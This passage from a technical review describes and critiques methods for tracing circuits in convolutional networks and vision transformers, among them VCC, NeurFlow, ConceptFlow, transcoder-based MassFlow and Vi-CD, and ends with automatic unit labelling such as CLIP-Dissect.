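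$$S(x)=-\,\nabla_{f_j(x)}\,\big\lVert f_l(f_j(x))-q_l\big\rVert_2\cdot v$$

(The paper prints this without the minus sign, but its explanation of a positive score requires one.) The link's weight is the share of the later concept's segments for which $S(x)$ is positive. To rule out chance results, the researchers compare this weight with 20 scores from random images.

This weight measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. If an earlier concept brings all 40 segments slightly closer, the weight is 1. If it brings 20 much closer and pushes 20 slightly away, the weight is 0.5, which is also the value expected by chance.

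The choice of direction can also make a link misleading. In the example, a classifier that reads out dogs perfectly would use (2, −1), but strengthening the dog concept changes G and H in the direction (2, 1). A step along (2, −1) raises the dog reading and also lowers the wheel reading, so a positive link from "dog" might exist only because the later concept responds negatively to wheels.

In VGG16, the method found a "wheel on the road" concept for tow trucks, with links from separate wheel and asphalt concepts in the previous layer. ResNet50 averaged 10.4 concepts per class in the first of four selected layers and 3.0 in the last. According to Kowal and colleagues, the final concepts typically divide the image into foreground and background.

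### How well the directions hold up

Kowal and colleagues validated each step separately. In ResNet50, the average segment covered 4.2% of the image in the first selected layer and 11.9%, 23.9% and 47.9% in the next three. Segments from an earlier method, which divides images by colour, averaged about 2% in all four layers. The growth is consistent with later units covering a larger area of the image, but the procedure largely guarantees it by cutting up later segments to make the earlier ones.

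To test the concepts, they chose one at random in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations while the network classified images from 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. This is evidence that the network uses the concept directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. In layers that follow a ReLU, a cluster centre has no negative values, so subtracting it only lowers activations, whereas subtracting a random direction with mixed signs would raise some and lower others. Subtracting the direction of a concept from a different class would have been a better control.

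To test the links, they averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class logit. In every model they report, this average correlated positively with the sum of the logits that the network gave to the concept's segments. Because they summed the logits instead of averaging them, a concept can score higher just because it has more segments. They also didn't remove any links to see what changed.

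VCC takes about 15 minutes for four layers but 36 hours for every layer of a network. Kowal and colleagues have no automatic rule for choosing layers, and they acknowledge that setting the number of segments differently could change the circuit.

### Grouping the units that share a concept

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *NeurFlow* that methods like VCC can't show which parts of the model are responsible for a concept. *NeurFlow* works with single units and groups them, starting from the class logit and working backward.

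They cut a class's images into patches of various sizes and define a unit's concept as the set $T_a$ of the 50 patches that activate unit $a$ most. The units that matter to $a$ are those in the previous layer whose removal changes this set most:

$$S_a=\arg\min_{|S|\le\tau}\;\big|T_a^{\setminus S}\cap T_a\big|$$

Here $T_a^{\setminus S}$ is the new top 50 after removing the units in $S$, and $\tau$, usually 16, is the maximum number of units the method may choose. If 15 of the original 50 patches remain in the top 50, the removal has changed 70% of the concept. Trying every set of 16 units would take far too long, so the method scores units by integrated gradients and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. It can therefore keep H, whose score for the dog unit is negative.

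The method repeats this for each chosen unit, layer by layer, and then forms the groups:

1. Cluster each unit's 50 patches by the activations they produce. A unit like G might have one cluster of dogs and another of wheels.
2. Cluster these clusters across all the chosen units in the layer.
3. Put units in the same group if they have patches in the same larger cluster. A polysemantic unit can belong to several groups.
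4. Score each link between units separately for each cluster of the later unit's patches, and add up the scores between two groups to get the weight of their link.

The fourth step allows a wheel unit to link strongly to G's wheel patches and weakly to G's dog patches. A single link between the two units would mix the strong and weak links together.

### Keeping and removing the chosen units

Cao and colleagues tested the chosen units in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet by removing them and, separately, by removing everything else in the same layers. Kwon and colleagues had run only the first test with GCC. For 50 classes, removing the chosen units always lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random units. In GoogLeNet's layer 5a, removing the chosen units reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing random ones had little effect. Keeping only the chosen units preserved accuracy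 much better than keeping random ones. Accuracy was less stable when $\tau$ was 4 or 8, and the drop became negligible at 20 or 24.

The second result is less surprising if the sets are large. With $\tau=16$, the layer below the logit contributes 16 units, and each of those can add 16 from the layer before, so that earlier layer can contribute up to 256. Each set is also specific to a class. If the researchers tested each set on images of its own class, as the setup suggests, the choice of units leaks the label, as in the pruning test by Wang and colleagues.

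Cao and colleagues checked whether the set was complete by adding 50% more units, those ranked highest by the contribution scores of Khakzar and colleagues. The extra units made almost no difference in ResNet50 but improved accuracy by 25% at layer 5b of GoogLeNet, so the original set for that layer had left out units that mattered.

The researchers tested the link scores separately by removing random sets of units and measuring how much the later unit's top 50 patches changed. For single units, the correlation between this change and the score exceeded 0.6 in every layer and was almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation weakened as the sets grew, as one would expect if units can replace each other. Removing units chosen by the size of their weights, as in the early work on InceptionV1, changed the patches less than removing units chosen by link score, but the average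 difference was only 8 percentage points in ResNet50 and about 1 in GoogLeNet.

The units NeurFlow chose also overlapped substantially with those that Khakzar and colleagues' scores select, with an F1 of 0.72 in ResNet50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap with NeuCEPT's units was lower, at 0.49 and 0.56. Some agreement with a method that scores contributions to the class logit is unsurprising, since NeurFlow starts from that logit.

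None of these accuracy tests depends on the groups, because the method chooses the units before grouping them. A different clustering would give the same accuracy but different nodes and links. Cao and colleagues switch off whole groups only in their work on misclassified images.

### Giving each filter a distribution over named concepts

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of named concepts and scores each filter on all of them. This requires labelled data and a special output stage, which learns how much attention each part of an image should give to each concept.

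A visualisation tool produces a "learning image" for each filter, showing the patterns the filter captures. The method overlays this image on the input, runs the result through the network and records the attention to each concept. Attention scores add up to one, so a filter might score 0.5 for "cornered shape", 0.3 for "digit 7" and 0.2 for everything else.

The method then compares filters in adjacent layers across many images. It ranks the images by how strongly the first filter scores on one concept, ranks them again by how strongly the second scores on another, and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

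$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $r_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of images. If four images have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 for "cornered shape" and 1, 2, 4, 3 for "digit 7", the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. When its absolute value reaches a threshold, the method draws a link between the two concepts. It considers only each filter's highest-scoring concepts and leaves out links from a concept to itself.

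Mu and colleagues also divide each row of correlations by its total and treat the results as probabilities that one concept turns into another. For example, a row of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 becomes 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The division doesn't add any evidence that one concept turns into another.

Such correlations could arise in at least two other ways. Both filters' scores come from altered versions of the same photograph, so a picture of a seven can raise the score for "cornered shape" in one filter and "digit 7" in the other without any signal passing between them. And because attention adds up to one, a rise in one concept lowers others. This tends to produce negative correlations, which the absolute value turns into links.

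The experiments used two small networks. One had three layers and classified digits as even or odd with 99.6% accuracy, using 21 concepts ranging from strokes to whole digits. For the digit 7, vertical strokes and curves led to a cornered shape, which led to the digit. The other network had five layers and classified ten animals as carnivores or herbivores with 83.9% accuracy, using 49 concepts.

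Mu and colleagues tested the links by setting the weights between linked filters to zero. In the digit network, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after they removed nearly 30% of the connections. When they removed only connections between unlinked filters, accuracy was still around 60% after nearly 95% were gone. This is good evidence that the linked connections matter as a set, but it doesn't confirm the concept names assigned to them, because removing a weight blocks everything that passes through it.

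The animal network gave a weaker result. Removing linked connections didn't cause the steepest decline, but accuracy eventually fell to 40%, below the 60% that the other pruning methods reached. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning destroyed essential semantic structure. But the two classes were split 60 to 40, so a network that always predicted the less common class would also score 40%.

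### Removing the dog and keeping the wheel

To remove "dog" from G and H without affecting "wheel", one can subtract a multiple of the direction (2, 1), which lowers $2G-H$ and leaves $2H-G$ unchanged. Setting either unit to zero damages both readings. But in a layer with 2,048 channels, a direction will usually have some weight on nearly all of them, so it doesn't single out a small part of the network for further study.

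NeurFlow would give a short list of units, which is easier to inspect and trace. But here G and H would belong to both the dog group and the wheel group, so switching off either group would remove both concepts. Groups are most useful when they share only some of their units, and how many they share depends on the clustering.

ConceptFlow might describe G as mostly "dog" and H as mostly "wheel". These descriptions are fair, but they omit the subtraction that separates the concepts. A correlation with a later dog unit also wouldn't show that either G or H affects it.

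Splitting the units as in DUNE would divide G into parts equal to $2d$ and $w$, and H into parts equal to $d$ and $2w$. Switching off the two dog parts removes only the dog, as long as someone notices that they belong together. The split is this clean only because the layer below has separate units for dogs and wheels. If that layer mixes them too, dividing the incoming weights can't fully separate the concepts.

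## Tracing paths through vision transformers

Suppose a unit in the second block of ViT-Base responds to a wheel in the lower left of a photograph. The unit adds its output to the residual stream at the wheel's patch, and nothing in the next seven blocks uses it. In the tenth block, an attention head moves it to the class token, where a unit in the eleventh block uses it to raise the logit for "cab".

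A maximum-activation path would include a unit from each of the seven blocks that had no part in this, and it would omit the attention head. An MLP block processes each position separately, so without attention the wheel could not affect the class token. GCC would find no strong link from the wheel unit to the third block, so its circuit would end at the wheel unit. The influential paths of Wang and colleagues also omit the attention head, because they consist of one MLP unit from every block.

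Some researchers get around this by training a sparse substitute for part of the model and tracing its features instead of the model's own units. Others trace the connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks rather than between individual units.

### What makes a transformer harder to trace

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) lists several obstacles besides the skipped layers. Units in vision transformers tend to be more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks. Attention also makes information harder to trace, because any position can draw on any other.

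The number of positions makes paths through a vision transformer much harder to trace. Studies of language models mostly use prompts of a few words, but ViT-Base uses 197 positions for one photograph. That gives 38,809 pairs of positions for each attention head, or about 5.6 million across the model's 144 heads. A circuit that treated each pair as a possible link would be too large for anyone to read.

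Gradients are also noisy in vision transformers, which affects every method that multiplies activation by gradient. A small change to the image can change the gradient a lot, even if the model's answer stays the same.

### Replacing the residual stream with features

The residual replacement model deals with skipped layers by using different nodes, which describe the residual stream itself. Everything an early block passes to a later one goes through this stream, so the stream after each block contains all the information available to the rest of the model. Links between adjacent layers are therefore enough. In the example, the wheel would appear as a feature of the stream after the second block, after the third, and so on until the eleventh block used it.

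To get these nodes, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the stream after each block. It converts the vector $x$ at one position into a much longer list $z$, sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero, and rebuilds the vector from what remains:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. A feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, as a concept does in VCC, but the autoencoder learns all the directions together and uses only a few at a time. The part of $x$ that it fails to reconstruct, $x-\hat x$, becomes an error node in the circuit. In a blind comparison, 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer.

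The importance of a link from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset and $m$ is the target class's logit minus the mean logit of all classes. Suppose $u$ is 5, its median is 1, each increase of 1 in $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each increase of 1 in $d$ raises $m$ by 2. The link's importance is then 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4.

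Both subtractions address problems with earlier methods. A feature that is equally active for every image scores zero, as in percentile ranking, because its activation equals its median. A change that raises all the logits equally, and so leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, doesn't affect $m$.

The search works backward from the answer:

1. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features with the greatest importance for the target class.
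2. In the layer before, add up each feature's importance over its links to the features already kept, and keep the $k$ with the highest totals.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

This method resembles the backward sweep in CLA, except that every link's score includes its effect on the logit. In the small network used earlier, the method would never reach E because E's gradient is zero.

To make the search practical, the researchers average each feature over all positions, which reduces the number of backward passes by a factor of about 200 and cuts the time per image to a few seconds. They also use LibraGrad, a method that reduces noise by removing and rescaling some of the routes that gradients take back through the model.

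Averaging discards where features appear in the image. In InceptionV1's car circuit, the weights showed windows above wheels, but a residual replacement circuit could include a wheel feature and a window feature without showing how they are arranged, unless a separate feature encodes that. It also couldn't show information about the wheel moving from its patch to the class token.

### How much of the answer the features preserve

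The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of $m$ that a circuit keeps, with an empty circuit at 0% and the whole model at 100%. They used 1,500 ImageNet images and averaged over circuits of different sizes. The table gives the results for an ordinary vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Circuit | Ordinary ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
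| Features ranked by their effect through all later features | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features ranked by their effect through the features already kept | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Raw neurons, with both improvements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The gain from correcting the gradients is larger than the gain from following links to the chosen features, so the noise was a serious problem. Features also preserve far more of the answer than raw neurons do. (The "neurons" here seem to be the individual numbers in the residual stream rather than MLP units, so this isn't a test of a maximum-activation path.)

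These figures have two limitations. The researchers cap faithfulness at 100%, so a circuit that overshoots the model's own value of $m$ still scores 100%. The scores also average over many circuit sizes, while the example diagrams show only three features per layer, so the 94.1% figure doesn't apply to the circuits in the diagrams.

Removing the circuit and leaving everything else in place eliminated 99.6% of $m$ in the ordinary model, but removing random features eliminated 78.1%, so the result is weaker evidence for the circuit than the first figure alone suggests. In a third test, which covers the links, removing the chosen features in one layer lowered the chosen features in later layers by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The links therefore reflect real influence, but much of the measured drop would occur with any features.

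In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the first six layers contain mainly features for green. Features for round shapes follow, then features for round fruit, and finally a feature that is active only for Granny Smiths. Another circuit starts from a feature for the upper half of a curve rather than from a class. Colour contrasts lead to a line feature, lines lead to a curve feature, and lines and curves together lead to the half-curve feature. Earlier researchers found the same order in InceptionV1, even though its architecture is very different.

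Many of the strongest links join features with nearly the same direction. Like the repeated channel numbers in ResNet50, these links mostly show the residual stream carrying a feature forward unchanged. The researchers also acknowledge that the method captures what attention and MLP blocks do only indirectly, through gradients. A circuit can show that green and round lead to "Granny Smith", but not which attention head or MLP block combined them.

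### Circuits built from transcoder features

A transcoder replaces the MLP block instead of the residual stream. It learns to produce the block's output from its input, using a few features at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract concepts. Anger, for example, has no shape or colour, but an icon can suggest it with fire and a scowling face. They traced circuits for 3,000 icons to find out whether the models use such concrete cues as intermediate steps.

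Each of the twelve transcoders has 49,152 features, of which at most 1,024 are active at any position. That is a small fraction of the features, but more than the 768 numbers the MLP block outputs. When Ding and colleagues replaced all twelve of CLIP's MLP blocks with these transcoders, accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The altered model gave the same top answer as the original for 90.2% of the images, so for about one in ten images the circuit may describe a different decision from the original model's.

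The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is activation times derivative:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}=a_s\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\big)$$

The second form follows because the stream is a sum. Feature $s$ adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream, and feature $t$ takes the dot product of the stream and its own encoder vector. If $s$ has an activation of 6 and the two vectors have a dot product of 0.5, the edge is 3. The blocks needn't be adjacent, so the wheel feature in the second block could have a direct edge to a feature in the eleventh.

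The formula is approximate because it treats layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling and takes the set of active features as given. It also covers only routes that stay at one position. For routes through attention, Ding and colleagues refer to an earlier derivation for language models.

### Dividing up the credit with MassFlow

Ding and colleagues start from the logit for the correct concept and trace all positive edges backward. (CLIP's logit is the similarity between its vectors for the image and for the concept's name. DINOv2 has no text half, so they report results for two substitutes for the name's vector: the average vector of other icons for the same concept, and the sum of what the transcoder features most associated with the concept add to the stream.) They then measure each feature's importance by its MassFlow. The logit has a MassFlow of 1, and every node divides its own among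 the nodes that feed it, in proportion to their edges:

$$MF(s)=\sum_{t}\frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}}\,MF(t)$$

If the logit receives an edge of 3 from feature F and an edge of 1 from feature G, F gets 0.75 of the credit and G gets 0.25. If F receives an edge of 2 from H and an edge of 1 from J, while G receives an edge only from H, then H gets two-thirds of F's credit and all of G's, which makes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. J gets the remaining 0.25. The four features' credits add up to 2 rather than 1 because the same credit counts once at each step.

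MassFlow has some advantages over ranking by activation. In the small network, it assigns 1 to D, 5/6 to B, 1/6 to C, and 0 to A and E. Rescaling a feature doesn't change the result, because it multiplies all the edges into that feature by the same factor, which the division cancels.

But MassFlow, like GCC, discards the size of the effect and ignores negative links. If a third feature had an edge of −2 into the logit, F and G would still get 0.75 and 0.25, even though that edge might distinguish "angry" from a similar concept.

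### Where the flow concentrates

In CLIP, MassFlow peaks in the first two blocks and again in the fifth and sixth, then falls sharply after the seventh. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the model establishes its most important routes early.

The first peak is weak evidence for that. If every node drew equally on the image embedding and each earlier block, half of the credit would pass through the first block, a seventh through the sixth and a thirteenth through the twelfth, because credit from later blocks travels backward to the start. The second peak is more informative, since this effect alone would produce a steady decline.

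The paths that carry most of the flow are short. Their average length is 3.86 in a model with twelve blocks, and the longest has a length of 10. This supports the objection to paths with one unit per block, which would have to include units from many blocks that these paths skip. Only 2,308 of the 3,000 images had any path that met the cut-off for this analysis.

Features for colours, shapes and textures have the largest share of the flow in every layer, but the share for objects, abstract ideas and text gradually rises across the layers. DINOv2 showed a similar distribution over layers and a similar shift.

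Ding and colleagues tested whether the intermediate concepts were meaningfully related to the answer by asking people to judge 300 pairs, each made up of a high-flow concept and its target. Among the pairs on which most annotators agreed, 74.6% had a specific relation, such as that between fire and anger, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired concepts with the wrong targets. However, people can see such a relation between two words whether or not the model uses it.

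### A separate route for written words

For icons that spell out the concept, CLIP often used a different kind of path, which began with visual features and ended with features for text. One path for the word "bang" went from black strokes to bright cartoon features, then to a feature for fonts, and then to the logit. When Ding and colleagues grouped paths by the types of concept along them, these paths formed a clearly separate group.

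The labelling could account for part of this. A feature can only be named after things in the image, and an icon that consists of a word contains little to name except text. But DINOv2's paths for the same icons had much less text in them. If the labels alone had produced the pattern, it should have been about as strong in both models. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since CLIP learned from images with captions and DINOv2 from images alone.

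### Disturbing the circuit and restoring the rest

Ding and colleagues tested whether the circuits affect the answer by adding random noise to the features on the highest-flow paths. At the strongest of four noise levels, disturbing 10% of the flow reduced the probability of the correct concept by a factor of about 4, and disturbing 90% reduced it by a factor of about 30. Adding noise to the same number of features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1%.

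A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the control is a fairly weak test. As with GCC, the researchers report matching the controls by number, not by activation or layer. About 95% of the features are inactive for any given image, so most of the randomly chosen ones were probably inactive too, and disturbing them may have had no effect.

A second test, which the GCC study did not include, kept the circuit and disrupted everything else. The circuit alone did no better than a random set of the same size, and the logit stayed close to its value with everything disrupted. Ding and colleagues then restored features from outside the circuit, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% of them brought the logit to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. At 4%, the three control conditions were still at 22% to 24%.

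Ding and colleagues describe the circuit as a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement, though the feature counts make "small" doubtful. An average circuit has 162 of the 589,824 total features. If the percentages refer to all features outside the circuit, then 3% to 4% is roughly 18,000 to 24,000 features, which is more than a hundred times the size of the circuit and most of the 29,000 or so features active for a typical image. If they refer only to active features, the complement is about 900 to 1,200 features, still several times larger than the circuit.

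The evidence that the circuit is necessary is much stronger. When Ding and colleagues restored all the other features but left the circuit disrupted, the logit stayed near its lowest level. So the model can't produce this answer while those 162 features are corrupted with noise, although switching them off might do less damage. In the terms introduced with GCC, the circuits do well on completeness but badly on faithfulness.

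The traced paths also depend on the quality of the transcoders, whose features may not be clearer than the units they replace. In Bağcı and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, the top-activating images for transcoder features were no more alike than those for ordinary MLP units. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their features may still be polysemantic and that the transcoders may miss relevant information.

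### Tracing the language half of a larger model

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the same approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that gives written answers to questions about images. They placed a transcoder in each of the 34 layers of its language decoder. A separate vision encoder first turns the image into 256 vectors. The circuits don't extend into that encoder, so they show only how the decoder uses visual information that the encoder has already extracted.

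Much of the process is manual. An algorithm calculates the edges, but human experts then look at what activates each feature and merge those they judge to have similar roles into the nodes of the final circuit. For a picture of Mars, the circuit led from visual features of planets to a feature for Mars, with a side branch to space shuttles, although the picture contained none. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the Mars features and activated features from a circuit for Earth, the later features and the model's answer changed to Earth.

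That is direct evidence that those features affect the answer, but it is one example that the researchers chose. They acknowledge that the human effort required makes quantitative evaluation difficult. A different group of experts might also merge the features differently and get another circuit.

### Connections between heads and MLP blocks

Vi-CD, which Żukowska and colleagues introduced in *Seeing Through Circuits*, uses the model's own components as nodes, so it needs no trained substitute. The nodes are the image input, every attention head, every MLP block and the logits. An edge from one component to another means that the second uses what the first added to the residual stream, however many blocks lie between them. In the wheel example, the circuit could include an edge from the second MLP block to the tenth block's attention, and one from an attention head in that block to the eleventh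 MLP block.

To limit the number of edges, Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a block one shared input. A model with twelve blocks of twelve heads then has 2,041 permitted edges, compared with about 11,600 if each head had its own input. The drawback is that the circuit can show that information enters the tenth block's attention, but not which head uses it.

The method uses activation patching. For each photograph, it needs a corrupted version in which the object is missing but everything else is as similar as possible. Żukowska and colleagues took these from an existing dataset in which software had cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. The input to component $v$ then combines contributions from both versions:

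$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u\to v\ \text{in circuit}}r_u(x)\;+\sum_{u\to v\ \text{not in circuit}}r_u(\tilde x)$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds for the original photograph and $r_u(\tilde x)$ is what it adds for the corrupted one. Suppose one head contributes 4 with the zebra present and 1 without it, while another contributes 3 in both cases. With both edges in the circuit, the next component receives 7. Removing the first edge lowers this to 4, but removing the second changes nothing.

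The search starts with the whole graph and removes edges one at a time:

1. Replace what passes along one edge with its value from the corrupted image.
2. Run the model and see how much the logit of the target class changes.
3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier removals still in place.

The last step matters when components can substitute for each other. In the earlier example, where either P or Q alone could hold a target at its cap, Vi-CD would remove P without lowering the target, then keep Q because removing it too would lower the target. This avoids losing both, but the circuit contains Q rather than P only because the search reached P first. This dependence on search order may be one reason repeated runs don't always find the same circuit.

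The corrupted images determine what a circuit can contain. Because the background is the same in the original and corrupted images, an edge that carries only background information makes no difference and is left out. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, since they wanted circuits for objects. But for the classifier that misclassified huskies as wolves because of snow, a wolf circuit from Vi-CD would omit the edges that carry information about the snow, even though the classification depends on them. Even a circuit with no edges would still have the background information from the corrupted image.

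### Faithful circuits with a tenth of the edges

Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified photographs of one class to search for each circuit. They then measured how often the model still gave the right answer when only the circuit's edges carried information from the original photographs. On ViT-B, accuracy was nearly perfect with fewer than 10% of the edges, which is about 200 by the count above. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed the same pattern.

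This tests faithfulness in the strict sense. The GCC circuits were never tested this way, and Ding and colleagues' circuits failed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a node in Vi-CD can be an entire MLP block with 3,072 units. Keeping 200 edges between large components may preserve far more of the model than keeping 162 features.

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge, and with EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over several steps using integrated gradients. EAP was barely better than removing edges at random. EAP-IG did better, but its circuits needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD's for similar accuracy, so if Vi-CD needs just under 10% of the model's edges, EAP-IG needs nearly all of them.

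That would mean gradient estimates for edges are close to useless here, which is surprising given how well corrected gradients worked in the residual replacement model. Noise may be one cause. Another may be that EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model, whereas Vi-CD accounts for the edges it has already removed. Żukowska and colleagues don't report combining EAP-IG with corrected gradients, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if they did.

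The results also involve some selection, because Żukowska and colleagues set the pruning threshold separately for each class, choosing values that kept over 80% of performance. The number of classes is also unclear. They describe extracting circuits for each ImageNet class, but their appendix refers to the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and lists thresholds for twenty classes.

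### Whether a circuit just favours its own class

Żukowska and colleagues measured a zebra circuit's accuracy only on zebra images. A model that answered "zebra" for every picture would score 100% on this test, so a high score doesn't show whether the model is good at detecting zebras or has become biased towards that answer.

The pruning rule could even encourage such a bias. For example, it would remove an edge that carries evidence for horses but has no effect on the zebra logit. After many such removals, the model may no longer be able to recognise horses but still have its evidence for zebras intact, so its accuracy on zebra pictures could rise. Żukowska and colleagues also tried a rule based on the probabilities of all classes, which should discourage this, but they again judged the circuits by their size and accuracy on the target class.

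Some evidence counts against an extreme bias. Random circuits of the same size do badly on the target class, so removing edges doesn't automatically favour that class. In an appendix, Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits for a pair of Imagenette classes and ran the result on images of both. A circuit that always predicted the same class would score 50%. They report that the merged circuits could distinguish the classes without further training, though they give the scores only as a plot.

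This reduces the concern but doesn't settle it. Two biased circuits might work well together because each supplies the evidence the other has lost. Imagenette's classes, such as churches and golf balls, are also easy to tell apart, while bias would be most likely to cause errors between similar classes. A direct test would run the Pembroke corgi circuit alone on pictures of Cardigan corgis and count how often it predicted "Pembroke". Żukowska and colleagues had circuits for both breeds but only compared which edges the circuits shared.

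### What the methods cost

Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once, which Żukowska and colleagues name as its main practical limitation. They don't give running times, but if each test needs one run per image, testing 2,041 edges on 128 images would take about 261,000 runs of the model for one circuit. Gradient methods can score all the edges together in a few runs per image. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks, so a model with 32 blocks would need far more tests, and each test would be slower.

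Using sparse features shifts computation to training. Ding and colleagues spent about 80 GPU-hours on transcoders and another 240 on tracing and testing circuits, for models with about 86 million parameters each. Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders for roughly 60 hours on eight much faster GPUs. Each new graph took 20 minutes, and collecting examples of what activates its roughly one thousand features took another 20 GPU-hours, before the experts began interpreting them.

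## Naming what each unit on a path responds to

The methods described so far return lists of numbers, such as channel 861 in one block of ResNet50 and channel 1374 in the next. A list like this explains something only once someone replaces the numbers with names such as "sky" or "wheel". The usual way to find a name has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large set of images and collect the ten or so that activate the unit most.
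2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of each image and crop the region where the map is highest.
3. Ask a person, or a model trained on both images and text, what the crops have in common.

Cropping helps because a photograph of a peacock in a garden also contains grass and sky. However, the crop can cut off part of what activated the unit, because each position on a 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels but draws on a much larger area.

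### Automatic labels

Thousands of units are too many to name by hand. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes two earlier ways to automate the task. Network Dissection uses images that people have labelled pixel by pixel. It marks the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then divides the area where those regions overlap a label by the total area the two cover. The unit gets the label's name if the result exceeds 0.04, a low threshold. If the regions and the label each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. The other method, MILAN, trains a model to imitate captions that people wrote for the images that activate units most.

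CLIP-Dissect needs neither pixel labels nor captions. It takes a list of 20,000 common English words and uses CLIP to estimate $p(t|x)$, the probability that word $t$ describes image $x$. It then gives each unit $k$ the word with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(t,k)=\sum_x\log\big(1+\pi_k(x)\,(p(t|x)-1)\big)-\log p(t)$$

The weight $\pi_k(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the unit's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is zero for all other images. The last term penalises words that fit the top images of many units in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng tested this scoring rule on ResNet-50's output units, whose correct names are the class labels. It gave the right label out of 1,000 for 95% of the units, compared with 15.9% for plain cosine similarity over all the images.

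Hidden units are harder to name because training doesn't assign them a class. Two evaluators compared the names of 500 random hidden units with each unit's top ten images, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match. The average score was 0.655. Crowd workers rated the names 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave 2.61 to names chosen at random.

Oikarinen and Weng also ran an experiment that is closer to how people read a path. For each image, they took the unit in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the predicted class, and guessed the class from that unit's name alone. They were right for 10.28% of the images, compared with 3.36% using names from Network Dissection and 2.31% using names from MILAN. Random guessing would be right for 0.1%, so the names helped, but they still failed to identify the class for about 90% of the images. Some of the names that failed may still be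 correct, since a unit can support a class by responding to a part or a background.

### Names that fit the pictures but not the unit

Suppose a unit's top ten images all show peacocks. "Blue", "feathers" and "peacock" describe all ten equally well. Choosing between these names requires images that separate the three properties, such as a blue car, a brown hen and a white peacock. If only the car activates the unit strongly, "blue" is the best of the three names. The top images rarely include such comparisons because they exclude images that don't activate the unit.

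CLIP-Dissect made this kind of mistake in the first layer of ResNet-152. Both it and human annotators chose "underwater" for a unit that probably responds to blue, and it chose "zebra" for one that probably responds to stripes. The error is recognizable here because a first-layer unit takes input from only a few pixels and can't detect a zebra, but the same label would be plausible in a late layer.

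Top images also show only the extreme of a unit's range. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled pictures from the top 0.1% of a unit's activations, the names tended to fit well. Pictures from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, although names for colours still fit better than others. This is partly because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, or 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of examples beyond the top 0.1%. But GCC's root units only have to reach the top 1%, where many of these names no longer fit.

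A name that fits a unit's top images can still be wrong for the image being explained. A "wheel" unit might respond to a taxi's round headlamps, and the mistake would be easy to miss because the taxi also has wheels. Polysemantic units make such mistakes more likely. Covering the wheels and running the network again is one way to check. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports how well people predict the effect of covering part of an image. They were right 68% of the time when shown images optimised to activate the unit, and 60% without any. The optimised images therefore helped people only a little in working out what activated a unit in a particular photograph.

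Finally, a unit may respond to the absence of a feature. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. A unit can respond to this absence through negative weights from units that detect those snouts. Its top images would all show setters, and none would show what suppresses it. The paper proposes also looking for images that minimise the unit's value before the ReLU.

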